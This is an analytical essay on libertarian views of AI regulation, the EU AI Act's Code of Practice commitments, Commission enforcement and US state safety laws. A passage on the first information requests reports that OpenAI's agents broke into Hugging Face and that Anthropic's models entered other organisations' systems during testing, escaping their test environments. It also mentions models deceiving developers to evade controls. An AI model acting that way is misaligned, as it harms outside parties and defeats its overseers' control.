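Dean Ball is a classical liberal who thinks "almost every single idea in AI policy is bad". In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he opposes any pause or ban on AI development and nearly all AI regulation, including laws against algorithmic discrimination. He is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. Yet he wants the state to help manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events caused by people misusing an advanced model, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or power plants.

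He gives four reasons. The first is that catastrophes are very bad, and the second is that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state. Third, companies have too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, released a model that someone used to do $5 trillion of damage, a lawsuit could recover only a fraction of the loss. The fourth reason, which he says may be the most important, is that security agencies will take an interest in models that can serve as weapons whether libertarians like it or not, and he fears the agencies will then try to keep the technology for themselves.

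Ball therefore thinks libertarians who deny the danger are making a tactical mistake, because they have some chance of keeping the state's role small if they help define it early. He wants private institutions to stand between governments and AI companies, so that officials have some control but not too much.

The LessWrong writer and Soares want governments to slow or stop AI because they think AI itself may kill everyone. Ball wants AI development to continue, with limited oversight of misuse. He is a counterexample to the prediction that libertarians who think extinction unlikely will oppose all rules, but he makes an exception to his usual politics only for a narrow set of dangers.

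### What the exception covers in the EU rules

These arguments support some parts of the rules on general-purpose models much better than others, and none of them is a defence of the AI Act as a whole.

Article 55, which places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, is the easiest rule to defend. Ball's argument fits it fairly well. The argument from delay fits it less well, because the Act doesn't limit the size of training runs or make companies wait for approval. The tests it requires may postpone some releases, but the LessWrong writer doubts that tests imposed by governments would catch a dangerous superintelligence. FLI asked for a required certificate before release, which would have caused more delay than the rules that legislators adopted.

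Tabarrok's critic Kokotajlo is also lukewarm about this approach. In 2024 he thought that the policy debate had settled on testing and mitigation, and that large companies could easily capture such rules, so the firms that most needed to pause wouldn't have to. He named no particular law, but Article 55 relies on testing and mitigation. At a minimum, he wanted companies to report what their most advanced internal systems can do, so that nobody could build human-level AI in secret, and to publish what goals and limits each system is supposed to have and why they believe it has them. The documentation that the Act requires goes to the authorities and to firms that build on the model, whereas Kokotajlo wanted the public to be able to judge what companies disclosed. His most ambitious proposal was to put all research toward human-level AI in a single United Nations project, which goes far beyond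 anything the EU has considered.

In November 2024, Miles Brundage and Ball responded to the first draft of the Code in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. Brundage had been head of policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia. They wanted all the leading companies to publish their safety frameworks, and they wanted fuller protection for whistleblowers. In some places they asked for more transparency than the draft did. They thought that most information a provider gives to other firms should also be public, and that companies should disclose their security standards so that they would compete to improve them.

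They objected to the draft's list of systemic risks. Of the six it named, they would have kept cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation, because they thought a developer could measure these before release. They would have dropped large-scale discrimination and a further set of possible risks to things like "human agency" and "society as a whole", because nobody knows how to test a model for these in advance. They wanted any risk added later to be extreme, on the scale of more than $10 billion in damage. They also wanted companies to measure how much risk a new model adds to what existing models already allow.

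The final Code moved some way towards the commenters' position. All four risks it names are among the five they kept. It no longer lists large-scale discrimination separately, though providers must still look for other systemic risks, and the Commission's list still includes damage to fundamental rights. This doesn't show that the comment persuaded the drafters, since many others also wrote to them.

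Market-minded writers disagree more about documentation than about testing for weapons risks. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the documentation duty rests on developers' "particular responsibility" to keep regulators and downstream firms informed. Brundage and Ball accepted disclosure where it had a clear benefit, but not "transparency for its own sake". They complained that the draft's demand for details of training data could mean a few paragraphs or hundreds of pages, and that it might force small firms to reveal trade secrets. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at a free-market think tank, went further, testifying that America would lose its lead in AI if it copied the EU's duties on documentation and training summaries, according to the R Street Institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S.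 lawmakers*.

The duty to respect copyright is the hardest to justify under the exception for catastrophic risk, since a model trained on a novel against its author's wishes is no more likely to help someone build a weapon. In a summary of a 2023 Senate hearing that Tabarrok quotes, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read rationalist blogger on AI, lists a senator's question about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks among the things politicians care deeply about. The passage doesn't address the European rules. Another forum writer, who thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable, regretted that artists were organising to get stricter copyright rules for AI and expected most LessWrong readers to agree. Someone who said their own safety organisation had backed the Code also treated its copyright section as an exception, saying that most of the rest matched the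 safety policies companies already had.

A libertarian could defend the copyright duty only by arguing that anything that makes AI more expensive usefully slows its development. One LessWrong user, writing under the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug, proposed deliberately overregulating AI development for this reason. But the duty applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, including small ones whose models pose no threat, and the largest companies can best afford to comply. Kokotajlo would welcome a pause, but he said he didn't want more AI regulation in general, only rules he thought would work.

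Ball opposes the Act's approach to high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (February 2025) he attacks American state bills that borrow it. He cites the same upper estimate of compliance costs that Siegmann and Anderljung reported, 17%, and notes that it predates ChatGPT. He weighs this cost against fairly modest harms. The Washington Post found eight false arrests due to faulty facial recognition, and prosecutors dropped the charges in all of them. Ball argues that existing civil rights and consumer law can deal with most discrimination after the fact.

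Writers who make no exception for catastrophe tend to reject the law as a whole. *Regulating Intelligence* (2026), published on a British libertarian site, calls the Act a charter for "evasion and control" in its subtitle. Garicano, in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, calls for its repeal and mocks the idea that a model safely released months ago can be a systemic risk. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, in the same newsletter, Silicon Continent, blames the general-purpose rules partly on talk of the apocalypse, including FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and says that lawmakers "bolted" the new section onto a nearly finished text.

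If European safety groups were libertarians who made an exception for catastrophe, we would expect them to have supported Article 55 and opposed the rest of the Act, as Ball opposes its American imitations. Their uneven campaigning looks a little like this, but any group that cares mainly about catastrophe would divide its effort that way, whatever its politics. FLI's work on the rest of the Act is better evidence, because a libertarian exception for catastrophe gives no reason to ask for stricter high-risk rules, as FLI did in 2023, or to back a statement on bias and discrimination.

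## How prescriptive the EU rules are

Advocates' support for the EU rules counts against the libertarian-roots claim only to the extent that the rules take decisions away from companies. Someone who distrusts regulators could accept a law that told companies to write and follow their own safety policies. Article 55 states its four duties so briefly that they could lead to strict state control or to very little. The detail is in the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice, which expands those duties into ten commitments, and in the Commission's powers over a company that doesn't comply.

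### One model, ten commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text that a company must follow if it has signed the Code and is preparing to release its most capable model yet.

Commitment 1 requires the company to finish a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. Under the Chapter, the framework must cover when during development the company will run quick tests, what levels of risk it recognises, what safeguards each level calls for, and when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. The company must also state whether anyone outside it, including a government, influences its decision to go ahead, though it may answer that nobody does. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days, but the company doesn't need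 its approval.

The company must then identify risks (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, privacy, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". It decides for itself whether any of these others is a systemic risk in its model.

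For each risk it identifies, the company must test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be (Commitment 3). The testing must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the testers must be as good at drawing out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it. But the company picks the tests, and its estimate of the risk can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate".

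The company's own tests aren't enough. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with only two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The company must also know the older model in detail, so it can't usually excuse itself by pointing to a rival's more dangerous product.
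- The company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A company releasing its most capable model will rarely qualify for the first exception, so outside evaluation is closer to compulsory than short summaries of the Code suggest. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its control, and they must have enough time and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. However, the company chooses them, and they have no veto over the release.

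The company decides almost entirely for itself whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4). It defines tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Chapter calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify its size.

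One company's policy might be to release a model that can find unknown software flaws, provided it monitors users, but not one that can attack a well-defended network unaided. A rival might refuse to release either, or release both with tighter monitoring. All three policies could satisfy the Chapter if the companies justified them. But a company may not go ahead with developing or releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable by its own criteria until it has reduced those risks.

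The Chapter is loose about safety measures and more specific about security. Safety measures (Commitment 5) must be "appropriate" and withstand attempts to get round them, but the text gives only examples, such as filtering the training data or giving access to vetted users first. Security measures (Commitment 6) must at minimum protect the model against a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Chapter lists measures such as 256-bit encryption, a register of every copy of the model, and background checks on staff. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is weaker than one that anybody can download.

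By the time it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a report on it (Commitment 7). The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, all the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each test, and any outside evaluators' reports that the company is free to share. If the AI Office agrees, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. With a few exceptions, the company must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable.

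Commitment 8 requires companies to assign responsibility internally for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is adequate. Companies can divide these roles to suit their structure. The Chapter also describes one arrangement that automatically counts as sufficient, which includes a board committee and a risk officer who has no responsibility for research or products.

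The company must report serious incidents on a fixed timetable (Commitment 9). It has two days from learning of its model's involvement to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send progress reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must also keep technical records for ten years (Commitment 10), but it has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

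The table classifies each commitment by whether the text specifies its main point or leaves it to the company. "Shared" means that the text sets a real minimum and the company decides the rest.

| Commitment | Who settles the main point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Shared | Fixed topics and deadlines, company's own contents |
| 2. Identifying risks | Shared | Four compulsory risks, company's judgement on others |
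| 3. Analysing risks | Shared | Testing standards and outside evaluators, company's choice of tests |
| 4. Accepting risks | Company | Sets its own tiers and applies them |
| 5. Safety measures | Company | Examples only |
| 6. Security measures | Shared | Minimum attacker and listed measures, with substitutes allowed |
| 7. Model reports | Text | Fixed contents and deadlines |
| 8. Responsibility | Shared | Four fixed roles, company's choice of who fills them |
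| 9. Incident reports | Text | Fixed contents and deadlines |
| 10. Documentation | Text | Fixed records and retention periods |

The text determines what three of the commitments require, the company determines two, and the other five depend on both. Some of these classifications are close calls. A reader who thinks the list of security measures leaves companies little choice, and that a fixed table of contents is a weak constraint on a safety framework, would count four for the text, three for the company and three shared.

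The count also understates the company's freedom, because the commitments aren't equally important. The ones that the text settles are about reporting to the authorities, while the company decides how dangerous a model may be. The company must justify that limit to the authorities in writing and then keep to it.

Even so, nearly all the detail goes to a public authority and customers may see only a summary, which is not what people who prefer markets usually mean by disclosure.

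### The people who wrote it

The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of the Chapter, in three working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on AI risk, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge researcher who had worked on AI safety for the British government. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi of Oxford and Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, as vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel of Stanford as vice-chairs. Anderljung had co-written the 2022 study of whether the Act would have a Brussels effect.

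Several of the drafters came from AI safety, and the text they produced lets companies set their own limits. A proponent of the libertarian-roots claim could attribute this to an inherited preference, but the drafters were also constrained. The Code can only explain duties that are already in the Act, any company can refuse to sign it, and many other people had a say. In a statement published with the text, the nine mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". There was also no agreed measure of how much risk from a model is tolerable, so even a drafter who wanted the state to set the limit would have struggled to specify one.

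The rest of the statement is better evidence of these nine people's attitude to the state. They apparently wanted a strong regulator with few companies to regulate. They backed the staffing figures that the June 2025 letter had proposed for the AI Office, and they recommended paying technical staff well above normal government rates and sending recruiters to California. They also wanted a reporting channel for whistleblowers and a new unit to follow the latest research. They wanted less regulation on one point. They had assumed that only five to 15 companies would fall under the Chapter, and they warned that the compute threshold might soon catch hundreds of models. They therefore asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the strict duties to the most advanced models.

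### From the third draft to the final text

The third draft, of March 2025, had 16 commitments on safety and security, compared with ten in the final Code. Most of the difference comes from rearranging the commitments. For instance, a separate commitment to notify the AI Office became part of the commitments on frameworks and reports. Whistleblower protection, however, became weaker. The third draft had a commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers, while the final text mentions non-retaliation only as one possible sign of a "healthy risk culture", alongside anonymous staff surveys.

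The final Code also drops the separate commitment on outside evaluation. In the third draft, that commitment covered evaluation both before release, with an exemption for models that were safe enough, and afterwards. The final Code keeps both duties but moves the first to an appendix on testing and the second to a measure on monitoring. It also narrows their scope. The third draft called for outsiders to assess systemic risk, which included testing the model and would also let them say that the company's limits were too lax. The final Code requires only that outsiders test the model.

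After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an older one. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Academics and campaign groups could use these rules to check a company's claims without government involvement. This is probably the most market-friendly provision in the Chapter.

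### What companies were already doing

If the rules only repeat what companies already do, a person with libertarian leanings compromises little by supporting them. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports published with new models. For most of the measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

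This supports the advocates' June 2025 claim that much of the Chapter matched existing practice, but the comparison shows what companies had written, which may differ from what they did. Five out of more than a dozen can still be a minority, and a quotation can be relevant to a measure without promising as much as the measure requires. Stelling and colleagues state that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance and takes no position on the Code. One of them, Siméon Campos, founded SaferAI, which campaigns for the rules, so a similar comparison by someone with no stake in them would be useful. The study also covers a draft that the final Code had replaced by the time the study came out.

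Even where the Code exactly matches what companies already do, putting a practice into it changes the practice's status. A company can drop its own published policy when a competitor pulls ahead, but if it leaves the Code, it must still comply with Article 55.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over model makers form a series of steps, which Lawfare sets out article by article. It can require documents and information (Article 91). If these aren't enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code (Article 92). It can then require a company to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Before using the later powers, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue"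 with the company, and can make any promises the company gives there legally binding. EU competition law has a similar procedure.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Lawfare gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million for these violations too, which agrees with Article 101 of the Act.

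None of the market-friendly instruments includes anything like this. Courts can make a company pay for damage and insurers can refuse coverage, but neither can order a product off the market across 27 countries. Still, these powers fall well short of licensing, which would let a regulator block a model simply by not granting permission. Under the Act, a company may release its model unless the Commission acts, so a backlog at the regulator doesn't delay the release.

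The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogues aren't sufficient. It adds that in this respect "nothing changes in August".

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, probably on Monday 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. It fits the press coverage of Wednesday 26 August, when Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published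 the same day, Vice-President Virkkunen said that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August, which may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend and that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted.

The Commission sent questions about safety to the developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, it asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A separate set on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler notes that the letters were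 titled "Simple request for information", which is the mildest form available. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request before it faces a fine for not answering.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic discovered that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during testing. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, some experts think the Act's exemption for testing before release covers such incidents, but a Commission official thought the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including its development, so they may have promised more than the law requires.

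On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. The Commission now asked how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as they must, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which would limit what the Commission can learn from their reports.

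Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges the makers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 doesn't mention outsiders, so this is the Commission's interpretation. FLI wanted an outside testing requirement in the Act in 2023 and didn't get one. If the Commission's interpretation holds, even companies that never signed the Code must now have their models tested by outsiders, though they still don't need a certificate before release.

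The AI Office is issuing more precise guidance on parts of the Code. In October, after a workshop with experts from 19 organisations, it published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. That month it also released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8 with a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles. In late November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. This guidance doesn't change the text of the Code, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to claim that its practices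 are state of the art, so the rules may become more prescriptive without a vote.

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used its powers only to request information. It had announced no fines or orders to withdraw a model.

### Who does the supervising

A few months before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. By July 2026 the safety team had 38 people. Another 38 posts are still pending in the 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) reported that expansion as already under way.

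Whether 38 people are enough depends on how many companies they supervise. If the strict duties cover 15 companies, the most the drafters assumed, each company would get about two and a half people, and each may release several models a year. The AI Office can also draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist), and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career at Cambridge on existential risk, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, so people from AI safety have helped write the rules and now help enforce them.

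### Complaints from both sides

The industry thought the Code went too far. When it came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. The chief executives who had asked for a two-year pause a week earlier complained that EU rules on AI were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. A reporter at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) mentioned similar calls from a few member states. The head of Mistral AI had signed the chief executives' letter, yet within days his company agreed to sign the Code and called the rules "manageable". This suggests that at least one European developer found the Code less burdensome than the letter implied.

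Several advocates and members of the European Parliament thought the Code didn't go far enough. Transformer quotes The Future Society's complaint that providers got "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", since they identify the risks and set the limits. Providers do set the limits, but they only partly choose the risks, because four are compulsory. Pour Demain objected that companies don't have to publish reports on a model until after they release it, so a dangerous model could reach the market unchecked. The AI Office gets a report by the day of release, but that is too late to prevent the release, and the full version may come three weeks later. A group of EU lawmakers criticised "the last-minute removal of key areas" and the weakening of the rules on assessing and reducing risk. Civil-society groups, including digital-rights organisations, had complained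 that industry heavily influenced the drafting.

Some of the lawmakers' dissatisfaction extended to enforcement. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that after the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Virkkunen has since said that the company did notify the Commission. Both may be right if the company notified the Commission after publishing the post.

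The industry objected to the amount of work the Code requires, and the advocates objected to who makes the decisions. Both had a point, because the Code demands a lot of paperwork but leaves the main decision to the company. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the Code strikes a good balance, since a badly designed rule can also draw them.

### Supervised self-regulation

"Supervised self-regulation" means that companies write their own detailed rules and a public authority checks them and can impose penalties. The term fits the central part of the Chapter, where each company decides how much risk is too much, better than it fits the rest. Companies didn't choose the four compulsory risks, the reporting deadlines or the default of outside evaluation, and they can't escape Article 55 by leaving the Code. It would be more exact to say that the state prescribes a procedure in which each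 company sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

The effect of the supervision is harder to judge. A regulator that can recall a model could in practice push every company towards stricter limits by questioning any framework that looks lax next to a competitor's. It could also accept every framework it receives, and companies would learn to write frameworks they can always meet. Four months of enforcement are too few to tell which will happen. The EU's law on online platforms led to formal proceedings against large companies within months, but no fines in its first year.

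Because the rules are this mild, advocates' support for them is weaker evidence against the libertarian-roots claim. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a reader gave libertarian-leaning advocates a 40% chance of supporting the rules and other advocates an 80% chance. If the rules' mildness leads her to raise the 40% to 60%, learning of the support lowers her confidence in the claim from 50% to about 43%, instead of to 33%.

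The advocates' reactions to the Code suggest the opposite. In July 2025, The Future Society and Pour Demain objected to the discretion the Code leaves to companies, which is the feature that someone with an inherited distrust of the state would have liked best. The Act had already passed, so neither group needed to criticise the Code to get a law, and the criticism could have given undecided companies another reason not to sign.

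## Whether the same groups ask for the same rules outside Europe

American legislators offered advocates far less than the Commission, which had started from a binding law. Congress has passed no law on the most capable models, and the states that have acted rely mostly on disclosure. If advocates adapt their requests to each legislature, we would expect them to have asked Americans for disclosure and said little about licences or bans.

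### What American legislators would accept

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier draft, called the bill's method a "light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' plans.

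A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, its Action Fund, had co-sponsored with the campaign group Encode and Economic Security California Action, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. SB 53 left out parts of that bill, including annual outside audits and penalties of up to 30% of the cost of the computing used in training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047.

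New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The version the legislature passed would have let the state's attorney general block a model, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a comparison posted on LessWrong. From 1 January 2027, New York will require more detailed frameworks than California does, and reports within 72 hours.

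Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of developers of the most advanced models. From 2028, each large developer must each year hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that the audit covers only procedure. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, but doesn't judge whether its models are safe, so a company that followed a reckless framework could pass.

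The Illinois bill's arrangement is nearly the reverse of the Code of Practice's, under which outsiders test the model but don't audit whether the company kept to its framework. According to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill, which suggests that they didn't expect the audits to be very burdensome.

Proposals in Congress vary more widely, though none has passed. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release (Reason, 2025). A milder bipartisan draft from 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It would also, for three years, override state laws on developing models, according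 to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

The strictest proposal came that September from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who evaded the bans could face up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

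Licences and bans have sponsors in Washington, but a realistic advocate would have expected to get only disclosure rules and perhaps an audit requirement. Advocates had few opportunities even in the states. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills that year, of which only a dozen concerned AI safety in this sense.

### The Code and SB 53, measure by measure

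When Senator Scott Wiener revised SB 53 in July 2025, Transformer called it an "even lighter touch version" of the Code. Both the bill and the Code rely on companies to write their own frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same approach in most of the American and international schemes it examined. The table lists the main differences between the two, mostly from METR's comparison. The fines in its middle column come from the AI Act.

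| Measure | Code, Safety and Security Chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Named risks | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI commits autonomously |
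| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where needed | Published on the company's website |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office, with reasons for accepting the risks | Published, with a summary of the risk assessments |
| Outside evaluation | Normally required for a company's most capable new model | Not required; the company states how far outsiders took part |
| Security | Must at least withstand a specified kind of attacker | Company describes its own practices and must follow them |
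| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection is one example of a "healthy risk culture" | Legal protection for staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's law is stricter than the Code on some points. It protects whistleblowers directly, whereas the Code leaves this mostly to a separate EU directive that covers people with contracts under EU law. It requires companies to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It also treats a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls as a reportable incident, while the Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm done.

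The two laws differ most in their fines. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in Europe, and California would have to prove 600 separate violations to fine it that much. Under California's law, a company explains itself to the public, and the state can fine it for breaking its published promises. A company that signs the Code explains itself mainly to a regulator, which can question the explanation and order the model off the market.

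An advocate who welcomed both laws has therefore backed company-written frameworks twice, once with a supervisor and once with almost no supervision. The advocate may have adapted, or may have accepted whatever improvement was available. Advocates' requests from before legislators settled on a text are better evidence.

### What each group asked for

The groups below have all worked on the rules for the most capable models. FLI has campaigned in both Brussels and Washington. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is based in San Francisco, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is in Britain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington. SaferAI has concentrated on the European rules, so its requests can't be compared across countries. A dash means that the subject doesn't appear in these groups' main submissions, not that they oppose it.

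| Instrument | EU | US federal policy | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | FLI: certificate from an outside body before release (2023) | CAIS: licences for the most advanced models (2023). FLI: licence to distribute a model (2024). CAIS Action Fund: licences for export-controlled chips only (2025) | — |
| Third-party assessment | FLI: accredited outside auditors (2023) | GovAI: external audits (2023). FLI: auditors who can block a release (2024). ARI: a way to verify compliance (2025) | CAIS Action Fund and Encode: annual audits (2024) |
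| Published safety frameworks | FLI: rejected company codes as a substitute for law (2023) | — | FLI: welcomed SB 53 (2025) |
| Incident reports | FLI: firms using a system tell its provider about risks (2023) | FLI: compulsory reports of security incidents (2025) | CAIS Action Fund and Encode: within 72 hours (2024) |
| Liability | — | FLI: strict liability for the most advanced systems (2024) | — |
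| Fines | SaferAI: use of the Act's existing fines (2026) | FLI: penalties for AI with superhuman powers of persuasion (2025) | CAIS Action Fund and Encode: up to 30% of training-compute cost (2024) |
| Bans or pauses | — | FLI: moratorium on AI that could escape human control (2025) | — |

Britain has no column because the evidence there is too thin to fill one.

### FLI in Washington

In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy that recommended applying rules to high-risk uses of AI and left the details to committees. The Future of Life Institute responded a month later with much stricter proposals in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). It wanted the most advanced general-purpose systems to need a licence. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe and of net benefit to the public, and independent auditors employed or accredited by the government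 could forbid its release. The institute ruled out relying on "self-governance by profit-motivated companies" for the riskiest systems.

Brakel and Uuk had asked for essentially the same thing in Brussels a year earlier. President Biden's executive order on AI had used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but FLI recommended 10^25 "to remain consistent with the EU AI Act". That threshold would have covered fewer than ten systems at the time. A system could also qualify because it had 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or because of the amount of its training data or its score on a test, so that a company couldn't avoid the licence by using less computing.

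FLI also wanted liability rules. Normally, someone harmed by a product has to show that the maker was careless or that the product was defective. Under strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which American courts apply to blasting with explosives, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. FLI proposed this for the most advanced systems, because nobody can foresee all their risks and so no amount of care removes them. For the tier below, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it showed otherwise. People who prefer market solutions usually propose liability instead of licensing, but FLI asked for both in the same document.

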